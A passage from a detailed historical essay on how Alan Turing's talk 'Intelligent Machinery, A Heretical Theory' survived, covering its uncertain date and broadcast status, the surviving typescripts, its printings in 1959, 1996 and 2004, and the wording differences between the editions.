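# How Turing's "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" Survived and Was Published

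## The talk and the uncertainty about its date

"Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" is a talk of about 2,000 words by the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). He gave it in Manchester, in or about 1951, to the '51 Society, a discussion group with its own BBC radio series. He argues that people could build machines that think by teaching them much as a school teaches a child, and that such machines would eventually take control. Nobody has established the exact date of the talk. Historians also give conflicting accounts of whether the BBC ever broadcast it, mostly without acknowledging the conflict.

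By 1951 Turing had already done most of the work that made him famous. In 1936 he had described an imaginary "universal" machine that could do the job of any other calculating machine. During the war he broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park, work that was still secret in 1951, and afterwards he designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. By 1948 he was Deputy Director of the Computing Machine Laboratory at the University of Manchester, according to a chronology in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in March 1951. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who publicly disputed Turing's views on machines, congratulated him and trusted that "all your valves are glowing with satisfaction" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*).

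The talk is easy to confuse with other things Turing wrote in these years. "Intelligent Machinery", with no subtitle, is a report from 1948. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is the 1950 paper in the philosophy journal *Mind* that proposed what people now call the Turing test. "Can Digital Computers Think?" is a radio talk first broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. All three overlap a good deal with the Heretical Theory talk. The report already describes training a machine by pleasure and pain, the *Mind* paper discusses teaching machines and using randomness, and the broadcast considers machines that outthink people. In the broadcast, though, Turing puts the danger somewhere within the next thousand years and mentions switching off the power, while in the Heretical Theory talk he does neither.

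### The argument

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing argues against the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He grants that this seems true of ordinary commercial machines, which do one job quickly and reliably, over and over. But logicians had shown that very different machines were possible in theory. Such a machine could check proofs in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's system of formal logic. It could also report that a formula was provable or disprovable, but if the formula was neither, it would run for ever without answering. Turing does not consider this a defect, because mathematicians had worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years without finding an answer either.

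Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem raises a harder objection. However one builds the machine, it will fail to answer in some cases where a mathematician would succeed. Turing accepts this but points out that the mathematician makes a certain proportion of mistakes, while the machine, barring a breakdown, is always right. He thinks these mistakes come with the ability to find entirely new methods, and that the most reliable people seldom find one.

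The machine Turing wants is therefore fallible. It would sometimes make mistakes and sometimes produce new and interesting statements, and its output would deserve about as much attention as a person's. He admits that he cannot make this claim exact. Requiring only that the machine produce every true statement sooner or later would not be enough, because a machine that printed all possible statements would qualify. Its verdicts would be worthless, since true and false statements would be about equally frequent. He says that only the machine's actual reactions to circumstances could prove his point, "if indeed it can be proved at all".

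Turing also would not be satisfied with a machine so elaborate that it did well on any set range of tests. Its limits would show when it made the same sort of mistake again and again and could not correct itself or be corrected by anyone else. He would rather start with a fairly simple machine that learns from experience, and speed up its learning by choosing the experiences well, which he calls education. A designer could cheat by picking experiences that merely assembled a structure he had planned beforehand, which Turing considers almost equivalent to hiding a man inside the machine.

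His remedy is to divide the labour between a schoolmaster and a mechanic. A competent schoolmaster teaches the machine but is not allowed detailed knowledge of how it works inside. The mechanic who built the machine keeps it running but is not allowed to teach it. If he suspects a fault, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Since this division serves only to test the mechanic's good faith, Turing would not use it at the experimental stage. The machine has no hands or feet, does not eat and has no desire to smoke. It communicates by typewriter and spends most of its time on chess, Go and possibly bridge.

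He then sketches how the machine might work. Its memory is a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it, every game move and every card played. It also keeps what Turing calls "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times at which each had come up, and another might hold patterns of pieces on parts of a Go board. To make a choice, the machine looks up features of its present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and how that turned out, and chooses accordingly. When past cases conflict, a crude rule will do at first, such as taking the option with the most votes in its favour, but a well-educated machine would have worked out a better one. By then its memory might also include parts of its own configuration, so that it would begin to remember its thoughts.

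This only works if the machine can tell good outcomes from bad ones, so Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would treat whatever had regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable, and whatever had accompanied pain as undesirable. It might come to find signs of the schoolmaster's anger so ominous that he no longer had to "apply the cane".

The last component is a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s in equal quantities that the machine uses to make choices. Because of the tape, experience alone does not determine the machine's behaviour. The experimenter can also control some of the choices by faking parts of the tape. If he dictates ten choices with two options each, another machine has a chance of (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, of making the same ten by luck. Turing infers that about one machine in 1,024 "or more" would develop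 as far as the faked one. He warns against taking the figure exactly, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the faked machine may also have been lucky in its other choices.

Turing waits until the final paragraph to ask what would follow if such machines were possible. He expects great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and also on religious grounds unless tolerance has advanced a long way since Galileo. He thinks the intellectuals are probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concludes that we would have to expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a people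 has destroyed its machines for fear of becoming their servants.

### Lecture or broadcast

Turing's papers at King's College, Cambridge, include two files with typescripts of the talk, *AMT/B/4* and *AMT/B/20* in the Turing Archive. Both catalogue entries describe a lecture "given to '51 Society' at Manchester" and date it "c. 1951", and neither mentions radio. This is some evidence that the talk was not broadcast, because the cataloguers did mention radio elsewhere. In *AMT/B/5* they identify "Can Digital Computers Think?" as a Third Programme talk of 15 May 1951. In *AMT/B/6* they give both transmission dates, 14 and 23 January 1952, for "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", a panel discussion with Turing. They also record a note by Turing's mother, Sara, that the script of the discussion came with the BBC's consent, but they record no such note for the Heretical Theory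 talk.

The philosopher Jack Copeland reprinted the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004) and presents it there as a radio talk. In his account, *The '51 Society* was a discussion programme produced by the BBC Home Service at its Manchester studio and named after the year it first aired. Each week a guest gave a presentation and a panel discussed it. The regulars included Max Newman, Manchester's professor of mathematics; Michael Polanyi, a philosopher who held the chair of social studies; and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park.

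The only source Copeland cites for this is his June 2001 interview with Hilton. Hilton was on the panel, which makes him a very good witness to how the programme worked, but he was looking back fifty years. Copeland also attaches the footnote to his description of the series, one sentence after he says Turing took part, so it is unclear whether Hilton remembered Turing's appearance or only the programme.

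The series certainly existed. *National Superiority and Inferiority*, an entry in Wolfson College, Oxford's online library on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, records a 45-minute edition of *The Fifty-One Society* that the BBC taped on 18 March 1958 and broadcast eight days later on the Home Service in its North Region. This suggests a way to reconcile the two descriptions. If the BBC worked the same way in the early 1950s, Turing could have read his text to a gathering in Manchester and the Home Service could have broadcast a recording some days later. The text takes about a quarter of an hour to read aloud, which would leave half an hour for the panel. However, Turing calls his text "this paper" in its opening lines, which sounds more like an address to a learned society than a talk to radio listeners.

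Copeland seems to have changed his mind about whether the talk was a lecture or a radio presentation. He first published his edition in 1999, in a chapter titled "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing". *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones 2004), a study based on BBC transcripts, cites pages in that chapter for the May 1951 broadcast and the January 1952 discussion. Those are presumably the two broadcasts, which leaves the Heretical Theory talk as the lecture. This is an inference from a title, and a lecture can also be broadcast on the radio. But it fits the order of events, since Copeland interviewed Hilton in 2001, after the 1999 chapter and before he described the talk as a radio presentation in 2004.

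The 2004 text also acknowledges the permission of the BBC and of Turing's estate. This suggests a broadcast, since a publisher would have little reason to ask the BBC about a private lecture, but it may not be independent of the Hilton interview. An editor who believed in a broadcast because of that interview would have asked the BBC whether or not one had taken place.

Sara Turing's *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of the biography of her son that she first published in 1959, bears on the order of events because it dates his "first broadcast" to 15 May 1951. She was close to the event, having listened to the broadcast at his house while he refused to join her. But her details are not perfect. She places his broadcast second in its series and omits the physicist Douglas Hartree from the speakers, whereas Jones lists Hartree first, Newman second and Turing third.

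However, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied Turing's radio scripts, agrees with her that the May talk was his first broadcast. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot counts two broadcasts in all, the May talk and the January 1952 discussion. If they are right about the order, any broadcast of the Heretical Theory talk came after 15 May 1951.

Jones's account would also rule out a later broadcast. He writes that, apart from the January 1952 discussion, none of the speakers in the 1951 series took part in any further computer-related broadcast on the BBC. If he and Sara Turing are both right, the talk was never broadcast. But Jones may not have known of a regional discussion programme. His later article, Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, has an appendix of BBC broadcasts on computers and brains from 1946 to 1956 for which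 texts survive. It lists Turing only for May 1951 and January 1952. Jones calls the list selective, although it does include one regional item, a 1948 talk by the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter on the West of England Home Service.

The two confirmed broadcasts are well documented. The BBC's online index of listings from its magazine *Radio Times* includes the repeats of both the May talk (BBC's *Automatic Calculating Machines*) and the panel discussion (BBC 1952). Proudfoot reports that the BBC recorded the discussion in London on 10 January 1952 and paid Turing's train fare, his hotel and a fee of 20 guineas. She also quotes a BBC producer who met him in Manchester in 1950 and complained of "a definite hesitation in his speech". No listing, BBC script or dated letter has been found for the Heretical Theory talk. No recording of Turing's voice survives either, according to The Aperiodical's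 *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018).

The missing script is weak evidence that the BBC never aired Turing's talk. Proudfoot describes the BBC Written Archives as vast and only partly catalogued. They hold transcripts of several other editions, but Wolfson College, Oxford reports that they have none for the 1958 Isaiah Berlin edition, which was certainly broadcast. A broadcast of Turing's talk seems more likely than not, since a man who sat on the panel of the society he addressed described it as a radio programme, but it is much less certain than some later writing suggests. Gonçalves opens his article by stating without qualification that Turing made two BBC broadcasts in 1951, the May talk and this one. His reference for this talk is Copeland's text, so his statement is not independent evidence.

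In 2017 the computer scientist Jim Miles found a file of Turing's papers while clearing a storeroom at Manchester. According to the University of Manchester's announcement, *Turing’s lost letters found in storeroom tidy up* (2017), the file holds 148 documents, including Turing's handwritten draft of a BBC radio programme on artificial intelligence. The university did not name the programme or give its date. The obvious candidate is the May 1951 broadcast, his only documented solo radio talk, but the draft could also be for his contribution to the January 1952 discussion. If its wording matched the Heretical Theory talk, that would be the best evidence so far that he wrote the talk for radio.

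### The range of possible dates

The "c. 1951" in the catalogue may rest on little more than the society's name. If the programme was named for the year in which it began, as Copeland says, Turing cannot have spoken on it before 1951. But the series kept the name for as long as it ran, and it was still running in March 1958, almost four years after Turing's death. He could therefore have appeared in 1952 or 1953, and the catalogue description would fit just as well.

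The text gives little help with the date, because it mentions no recent event and Turing had been making parts of the same case since at least 1947. In a London lecture that year, which Copeland quotes, he asked for a machine that could learn from experience. Gonçalves regards the January 1952 discussion as the end of Turing's public defence of intelligent machines in the media, but that view depends on his dating this talk to 1951. The only firm end date is Turing's death in June 1954. If the talk was a broadcast and Sara Turing counted correctly, he gave it between 15 May 1951 and his death. If it was only a lecture, the first months of 1951 are also possible.

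## The typescripts and the first printing in 1959

Three typed copies of the talk survive at King's College, Cambridge, but none of them helps establish its date. Two are in the file AMT/B/4, which the Turing Archive lists as 16 sheets in an envelope. One has pages numbered 1 to 10. The other, typed through carbon paper, has pages numbered 96 to 101. The third copy, in file AMT/B/20, has six sheets.

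AMT/B/20 may be the top copy of the carbon, since the two are the same length. The catalogue gives no page numbers for AMT/B/20, so it can't confirm this, but matching line breaks and typing errors would. The ten-page typescript is certainly a separate typing, with only about 200 words a page, compared with about 330 in the six-page copies. Such wide spacing would suit a text for reading aloud or a draft with room for corrections.

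The cataloguers mention no handwriting on any of the three copies. They do note Turing's annotations in the Turing Digital Archive's entry for the May 1951 broadcast, *Can digital computers think?*, and his corrections and additions in its entry for the 1948 report, *Intelligent machinery*. The catalogue therefore gives no sign that Turing checked the surviving copies of the Heretical Theory talk, and someone may have typed one or more of them after his death. The date of about 1951 is for the talk, and not necessarily for these copies.

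### The carbon's page numbers

A six-page text that starts on page 96 presumably once belonged to something longer. One other typescript at King's is also oddly numbered. It is a copy of the *Mind* paper in a ring binder, with a title in Sara Turing's handwriting, and its pages are numbered both 2 to 40 and 146 to 184, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *Computing machinery and intelligence*. Somebody apparently fitted a paper that already had its own numbering into a longer sequence. If the carbon belonged to the same sequence, the talk came before the *Mind* paper, with about 43 pages of other material between them.

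A typescript for a planned volume of Turing's collected works would explain both sets of high numbers. Sara Turing announced in the 1959 preface to *Alan M. Turing*, her biography of her son, that the North-Holland Publishing Company of Amsterdam was to publish the volume. She also typed out at least one of his writings, a rough summary in French of his 1936 paper on computable numbers, and the Turing Digital Archive lists her copy. But no catalogue entry connects the carbon with the binder, so any link between them is conjecture.

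The carbon could also come from the typescript of the biography itself. The talk takes up six typed pages in the carbon and seven printed pages in the book (128 to 134). At that rate, the 127 printed pages before it would correspond to about 109 typed pages, or fewer after allowing for chapter openings and blank pages. That is not far from the 95 pages that came before the carbon. This is also conjecture, and it does not explain the numbers on the *Mind* paper, which is far too long to have fitted in the biography. But it is easier to test, because a duplicate of the printer's copy should share many of the errors in the 1959 text, apart from those the printer introduced.

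### How the copies reached King's

When Turing died in 1954, he left his manuscripts to Robin Gandy, a logician whose doctorate he had supervised and who was one of his executors. The 1948 report came down through Gandy, who wrote "Turing's typed draft" on its first page. The National Archives' catalogue, *The Papers of Alan Mathison Turing*, does not trace the Heretical Theory talk to that bequest or to Sara Turing's gift to King's in June 1960, which has its own section, K.

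AMT/B/4 instead belongs to a batch that the A. M. Turing Trust assembled. The Trust, founded in 1975, is a charity for education in computation, artificial intelligence and mathematical logic. The catalogue does not record who gave it the two copies. Another file in the batch holds two scripts of the January 1952 panel discussion. One has Sara Turing's note about the BBC's consent, and the other is marked "Please return to R.O. Gandy", according to the Turing Digital Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* The copies of the talk could have come from either Sara Turing or Gandy. The best place to look for an answer may be the British Library's *Turing Trust* file, which contains lists of the papers the Trust held.

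The Contemporary Scientific Archives Centre, which catalogued scientists' papers for British libraries, produced its first list of the Turing collection in 1977. The *Supplementary catalogue of papers and correspondence of Alan Mathison Turing FRS* (Alton and Harper, 1985) kept that list's numbering and began its additions to Section B at B.8, so AMT/B/4 must have been on the 1977 list. From 1977, researchers could therefore learn from a catalogue that King's had the talk.

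AMT/B/20 was in neither catalogue. It belongs to a batch of assorted papers that King's acquired between 1984 and 1996. The National Archives describes some of these as articles that their authors gave to the library and others as papers from the College's own administration. Turing was long dead by then, so the administration seems the likelier source. A file that King's College, Cambridge, catalogued in 2007 as *Publications* contains correspondence from part of this period about copyright in Turing's published and unpublished writings, and someone asking for permission might have enclosed a copy of the talk. But the batch also includes a magazine article with Sara Turing's annotations, according to the Turing Digital Archive, so AMT/B/20 may have been hers. The papers that Gandy's executor, Michael Yates, presented in May 1996 start at B/31, so AMT/B/20 did not come with them.

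### Sara Turing's biography

Sara Turing had a text of the talk within five years of her son's death. She was gathering material for her biography of him by November 1956, when she exchanged letters about him with I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1957 and 1958 they corresponded about the writing and publication of the book. Alton and Harper's summary of the letters does not mention the talk, although Good later became known for his argument, published in 1965, that machines could far surpass human intelligence.

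The Cambridge firm W. Heffer & Sons published the biography in 1959. Copeland writes that her text contains some errors. They could be hers, the printer's or an earlier typist's, since nobody has identified the copy she used. The published version of "Checking a large routine", a paper Turing gave in Cambridge in June 1949, had also contained several transcription errors, and a corrected version did not appear until 1984.

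In her preface, Sara Turing thanks Newman for scrutinising her typescript. Copeland says Newman was a regular on the '51 Society's panel, so he may well have heard Turing give the talk. If the typescript already included the talk, Newman read it before it went to press, which would be some reassurance that the 1959 text is right in substance, though not in every word.

In the preface she also explains why the book has two parts. Part One is mainly biographical, and Part Two gives more technical details, which she feared "might prove wearisome to the general reader". The page numbers place the talk in Part Two, almost certainly in the chapter on computing machinery. In the 2012 reissue that chapter, *Computing Machinery* (2012), opens with a long quotation from the mathematician John von Neumann, who describes Turing's imaginary computer as a black box reading a paper tape. This was a poor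 place for a talk that needs no mathematics and ends with machines taking control, because general readers who heeded the preface would have stopped before reaching it.

Alton and Harper's catalogue lists four folders of letters from the book's readers, including the French mathematician René Thom and the American logician Theodore Hailperin, as well as a folder of reviews and correspondence about a possible German edition. Where it gives the subject of a reader's letter, the subject is Turing's visits to America, his friends there or morphogenesis, his theory of how living things acquire their shapes, but never intelligent machinery. The entries are too short to rule out that some readers noticed the talk, but they suggest that people valued the book for other things.

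Cambridge University Press reissued the book in 2012 for the centenary of Turing's birth, describing it as "unavailable for many years", and lists no other edition between Heffer's in 1959 and its own. The reissue almost certainly includes the talk, although the contents list does not name it. The chapter on computing machinery runs from page 125 to page 132, and at roughly 350 words a page the talk would take up about six of those eight pages, leaving room for the material on von Neumann. The talk would not fit in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, the chapter with the closer title, which is only two pages long and begins with Turing's appearances on the radio.

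By 2015 the reissue was in its sixth printing, so the 1959 text may have reached many new readers, but the reissue did little to draw attention to the talk. In the new foreword, the logician Martin Davis discusses Turing's views on thinking machines but mentions only an essay and the radio. Dotsenko (2012), in a review of *Alan M. Turing*, praises the book's clear explanations of Turing's science but doesn't mention the talk either.

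### Available but little noticed

The collected works that Sara Turing announced in 1959 would have been a more obvious place to publish the talk, but they took decades to appear. In October 1966 Anthony Robertson, who was working on models of the brain, wrote to ask her for the unpublished work on morphogenesis because he understood that the collection "has not yet materialised". Jonathan Swinton's *A guide to the Turing morphogenesis papers* quotes the letter. Sara Turing was still corresponding about the project in 1971 and 1972. Three volumes came out in 1992 and a fourth in 2001.

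The obvious place for the talk was *Mechanical Intelligence*, a 1992 volume of Turing's collected works, but the talk appears to have been left out. That would help explain why the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it only four years later. The collected works were certainly incomplete. Swinton, who re-edited some of the morphogenesis papers, found that the editor of *Morphogenesis*, another 1992 volume, had dropped a section of one paper and several sheets of another without saying so. Even a text that was included could easily go unnoticed. Dawson (2007), in his review of *The Essential Turing*, notes that the four volumes have different titles and editors, and that many library catalogues do not list them as a set.

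Andrew Hodges published the standard biography, *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, in 1983. By then he could have read the talk in Sara Turing's book or in the King's typescripts. His *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes it as another lecture of 1951, separate from the two broadcasts, and directs readers to the original typescripts.

The talk was never lost in the ordinary sense, since it was in print from 1959 and British law required Heffer to deposit a copy of the book with the British Museum's library. From 1977, a catalogue entry for the typescripts also allowed a careful reader to check the printed text against them. But finding the talk took some luck or persistence, because someone looking for Turing's views on machine intelligence would naturally have started with the *Mind* paper and had little reason to look for more near the back of his mother's biography of him.

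## The editions of 1996, 1999 and 2004 compared

In 1996, thirty-seven years after Sara Turing's biography, the philosophy of mathematics journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the talk on pages 256 to 260 of that year's volume. In a short note at the top, the editors say that this "posthumous essay" begins an occasional feature for documents, usually translations, that were "otherwise not readily available".

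That was a fair description of a text whose only earlier printing was near the back of an old biography. The editors did not claim to have found the talk or to be the first to publish it. But they gave no date or source, and did not mention Manchester or the '51 Society. They called it an essay, so someone who knew only this printing would not have learned that Turing had read it to an audience.

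The one-sentence abstract at the end covers the random element, the analogue of pleasure, the teaching and the prospect of a machine more intelligent than humans. It omits the forecast that machines would take control and, oddly for a journal of this kind, Gödel's theorem. Whoever wrote it was also more cautious than Turing. According to the abstract, Turing contends that building such a machine "may be possible", whereas in the talk he contends that machines "can be constructed" which will simulate the human mind very closely.

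A notice at the foot of the first page reads "© P. N. Furbank, for the Turing estate. Reprinted with permission." Philip Nicholas Furbank (1920–2014) was one of Turing's executors, according to *Nicholas Furbank, 1947–1954* (King's College, Cambridge, 2015). In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland calls him Turing's literary executor and writes that the book would not have existed without his support. Furbank therefore backed both modern editions, although their wording differs. His permission shows that the estate was content to see the talk in print, but not that he had checked either text against a typescript.

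### Whether the journal copied the 1959 text

"Reprinted" literally means that the talk had been in print before, and the only known earlier printing is in Sara Turing's biography. That book would also have been the easiest copy-text for the journal, since photocopying seven pages is less trouble than getting a typescript from an archive. An editor who had worked from a typescript at King's would probably have thanked the college, but the only acknowledgement in the 1996 notice is to Furbank.

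However, the word "reprinted" in the 1996 notice may not mean much, because "reprinted with permission" is a stock phrase and publishers do not always choose such phrases with care. The corresponding notice in *The Essential Turing* (2004) begins "Printed with the permission of the BBC" rather than "Reprinted", although the talk had already appeared in 1959, in 1996 and in Copeland's own edition of 1999.

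The wording of the texts would be better evidence. Editors look for shared mistakes to tell whether one text was copied from another, because accurate copies agree whichever source they came from. The 1996 text has several readings that look like mistakes or repairs. If the 1959 text has the same ones, the journal either copied the biography or used a closely related copy. If not, the journal probably worked from something else, perhaps one of the typescripts.

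Copeland says that Sara Turing's text contains errors but does not list them, and nobody seems to have published a comparison. A reader could quickly make one from the 1959 book, or from the 2012 reissue if its *Computing Machinery* chapter includes the talk with the wording unchanged.

Furbank's papers might settle the question more directly. The files he kept as executor went to King's College, Cambridge, in May 2015, and the college's entry from the following month lists them as not yet catalogued. If they include his correspondence with the journal, a letter may show where the text came from. Until someone checks, the biography is the most likely source, but the only evidence for this is one word in a copyright notice and the fact that the biography was the easiest source to obtain.

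### Copeland's edition and the "Typist's Typescript"

Copeland worked from a typescript, which he identified for his readers. His edition first appeared in *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*, on pages 445 to 476 of *Machine Intelligence 15*. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the volume under 1995, but Copeland gives 1999. The earlier date is probably the year of the workshop from which the volume came. One of the volume's three editors was Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher who had known Turing at Bletchley Park.

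The edition appeared again in 2004 as chapter 12 of *The Essential Turing*. Copeland counts the talk among five papers in the book that Turing devoted entirely to artificial intelligence. The others are the 1948 report, the *Mind* paper, the May 1951 broadcast and a 1953 article on computer chess. Readers could now compare the talk with the writings it most resembles in a single volume, which neither the biography nor the journal had made possible.

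In a note on provenance, Copeland says his text comes from a typescript at King's, in file B 4, marked "Typist's Typescript". He does not say whether he means the ten-page typescript or the carbon. He mentions the printings of 1959 and 1999 but not the one in *Philosophia Mathematica*, so readers of *The Essential Turing* would not have known that a different text was in circulation.

The label implies that there was another typescript, presumably one that Turing had typed himself, and a handwritten correction near the end of the copy confirms this. Someone has added a missing phrase and written in the margin, "Inserted from Turing's Typescript". Turing would hardly have referred to himself this way, so the corrector was probably someone else, who had both copies and considered Turing's more authoritative. The catalogue mentions neither the label nor the correction.

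This makes the 2004 text more trustworthy than a typist's copy would normally be, because at least one person had compared part of it with the original. The corrector may not have compared all of it, since people who check a copy line by line usually find several slips, and Copeland reports only one handwritten correction. Perhaps the corrector noticed that one sentence read oddly and looked up just that sentence.

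Turing's own typescript may be lost. It could conceivably be the other version in the same envelope, but then Copeland would have had the better copy, and it is hard to see why he would have preferred the typist's.

His edition uses square brackets in two places, with slightly different meanings. His first footnote explains that words in brackets "do not appear in the typescript". That is true of the word "of", which he supplied, but the second pair of brackets encloses the phrase handwritten on the typescript. Quoting the sentence with its brackets but without the footnote makes Turing's words look like an editor's guess.

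### The missing phrase

The 1996 and 2004 texts differ in the passage about intellectuals who fear for their jobs. In the 2004 text, Turing says their work would lie in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", and he then restates this, after an "i.e.", as an effort to match the machines' intelligence. The 1996 text lacks the words about understanding the machines, and the intellectuals would have plenty to do "in trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up".

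The handwritten correction suggests how the sentence could have changed. This is an inference, and it has three steps:

1. Turing's own typescript contained both tasks, joined by "i.e."
2. A typist left out the first task, so that the copy went straight from "plenty to do" to "i.e. in trying to keep one's intelligence up".
3. Someone who had this faulty copy, but not Turing's, saw that "i.e." no longer explained anything and changed the sentence to "in trying, say, to keep".

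The second step is well supported, because the phrase is missing from the typed text of Copeland's copy and the marginal note gives its source. A typist could easily have left the phrase out by mistake, since the words "trying to" occur three times in quick succession and someone who looked away could resume at the wrong one. The phrase is 58 characters long with its comma and spaces, which is close to a full line on an ordinary typewriter. If it filled one line of Turing's typescript, the typist may have skipped that line.

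The third step is more speculative. It requires a copy that had the omission but not the correction, and King's may have one. The top copy would still have the gap if the carbon is the "Typist's Typescript", if AMT/B/20 is its top copy, and if somebody corrected the carbon after the two had been separated. Anyone who printed from the top copy would have had to make sense of the sentence without the correction, and that could have been Sara Turing, her printer or the journal's editors.

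The "say" in the 1996 text could also be left over from "trying to say", if somebody misread a heavily corrected page. Or Turing could have written the sentence in two ways, since the catalogue describes the copies in AMT/B/4 as two versions, but this seems less likely because the shorter sentence is so much weaker. He might have cut the phrase to save time, but he would have had little reason to replace it with a vague "say".

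In the fuller sentence, the intellectuals' new job is to keep up with the machines by interpreting their difficult statements. This fits Turing's claim earlier in the talk that machines might make "new and very interesting statements". It also makes his reassurance to the intellectuals only partly comforting, since they would stay employed by struggling to understand something cleverer than they are.

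The 1996 text omits all of this. Keeping up is only an example of what people might do, and nothing suggests that they would find the machines hard to understand. The sentence still makes sense, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### The smaller differences

Apart from misprints, punctuation and capital letters, the wording of the two texts differs in only six other places.

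| Passage | 1996 text | 2004 text |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to the argument from Gödel's theorem | "a more subtle kind of argument" | "a more subtle argument" |
| What experience does to a simple machine | "much more elaborate" | "more elaborate" |
| Why the machine has time for games | "not desiring to smoke" | "nor desiring to smoke" |
| The order of the memory | "These would be listed" | "This would be listed" |
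| An index for the game of Go | "patterns of men or parts" | "patterns of men on parts" |
| How the machine chooses | "the choice rules" | "the choice [of] rules" |

The one-letter differences may be scanning errors. The searchable text of the journal article comes from text-recognition software, which made mistakes such as "Tb make" for "To make". It could also have turned "on" into "or", or "nor" into "not". Only an image of the journal's page can show whether *Philosophia Mathematica* printed those readings. If it did, "men or parts" is wrong, because the "men" are the pieces and Turing means their arrangement on part of the board. "Not desiring" could be a typing slip, since R and T are next to each other on the keyboard.

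Software is much less likely to have added or removed whole words, so the other four differences are probably genuine. In one of them, the 1996 text is arguably better. It has "choice rules" where Copeland has "choice [of] rules", and his brackets show that "of" is not in his typescript. The addition also seems unnecessary. Turing has just said that crude forms of rule will do reasonably well, and he goes on to say that the machine can make progress despite the crudeness of its choice rules, meaning its rules for choosing. Adding "of" changes the meaning to the crudeness of how somebody chose the rules, which Turing was not discussing.

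"Much more elaborate" is harder to judge. It fits the rest of the sentence, in which the educated machine can deal with "a far greater range of contingencies". But Turing had written "much more impressive" just before, and a copyist could have repeated "much" by accident. The extra "kind of" could have arisen in the same way, since "kind" comes a few words earlier, although a typist could just as easily have dropped it as a repetition.

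"These would be listed" looks more like a deliberate correction. Turing has been describing statements, moves and cards, so a careful editor would expect the plural. Someone seems more likely to have changed his loose "This" to "These" than the reverse. Together with "in trying, say," this wording suggests that somebody tidied the text before it was printed in 1996.

That person probably did not prepare the journal's final pages. The 1996 text also has "Fermant's last theorem", "propably" and "mistken", and at least the first and last look like misprints rather than scanning errors. An editor who noticed a doubtful pronoun would probably have noticed a misspelt Fermat. The tidying may therefore have happened earlier, perhaps for the 1959 book, which would be a second reason to think that the journal copied the book. This evidence is weak, however, because a typesetter can introduce errors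 after an editor has corrected a page.

If the journal copied the biography with few corrections, Sara Turing's text cannot have been very inaccurate. Most of its errors would be among the differences in the table and the missing phrase, and her readers would have had nearly everything her son wrote.

Readers can probably check the typescripts online. King's College, Cambridge's *About the Archive* describes nearly 3,000 images of Turing's papers, in PDF files that readers can enlarge. Copyright kept some items off the site, but the entries for AMT/B/4 and AMT/B/20 both have a file to download. The last page of each copy is the one to check first, because it should show which copy has the handwritten phrase and whether any of them reads "in trying, say,".

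None of these differences changes Turing's closing forecast that machines would take control. After the sentence about the intellectuals, the 1996 and 2004 texts have the same wording and differ only in the title of Butler's *Erewhon*, which is in italics in 1996 and in quotation marks in 2004.

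## Copeland's commentary and the spread of the text

Copeland's introduction to the talk in *The Essential Turing* takes up nearly seven pages, including a reading list and the note on provenance, while the talk itself takes up just under four. In the 1996 printing, the talk came with only a short editors' note and a one-sentence abstract.

Copeland uses much of this space to connect the talk with Turing's other papers on machine intelligence. In the talk, for example, Turing gives the schoolmaster keys for pleasure and pain but says little about what pressing them would do inside the machine. Copeland points readers to the 1948 report, which describes a machine whose "character" can vary at random. Pleasure tends to fix the character, and pain unsettles features that had become fixed.

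Turing also explains only briefly in the talk why a learning machine needs a random element, so Copeland quotes an example from the *Mind* paper. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. They could try 51, 52 and so on until they reached 81, or pick numbers at random. Turing thought the random method better for learning, because a systematic search might first have to go through an enormous block with no solutions, and because there are probably many ways of behaving that would satisfy a teacher.

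According to Copeland, Turing mentions "indexes of experiences" only in this talk. The talk is therefore more than a popular version of the *Mind* paper, since it is the only place where he explains how a machine might look up its past choices and their results before making a new one.

In a footnote, Copeland suggests that the mechanic in the talk may reflect Turing's attitude to Tom Kilburn, F. C. Williams and the other engineers who built the Manchester computer. This is only a guess, and Turing gives a simpler reason in the talk for keeping the mechanic out of the classroom, to stop him from cheating.

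### Gödel's theorem and the learning machine

Copeland gives the most space to what Turing called the Mathematical Objection, the argument that Gödel's theorem and similar results show that minds can do things no machine can. The American logician Emil Post had formulated a version by 1921. The philosopher John Lucas made the argument famous in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended another version.

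In 1936 Turing himself proved one of the results behind the objection. He showed that no Turing machine can correctly decide, for every Turing machine, whether that machine is "circle-free", meaning that it will go on printing digits for ever.

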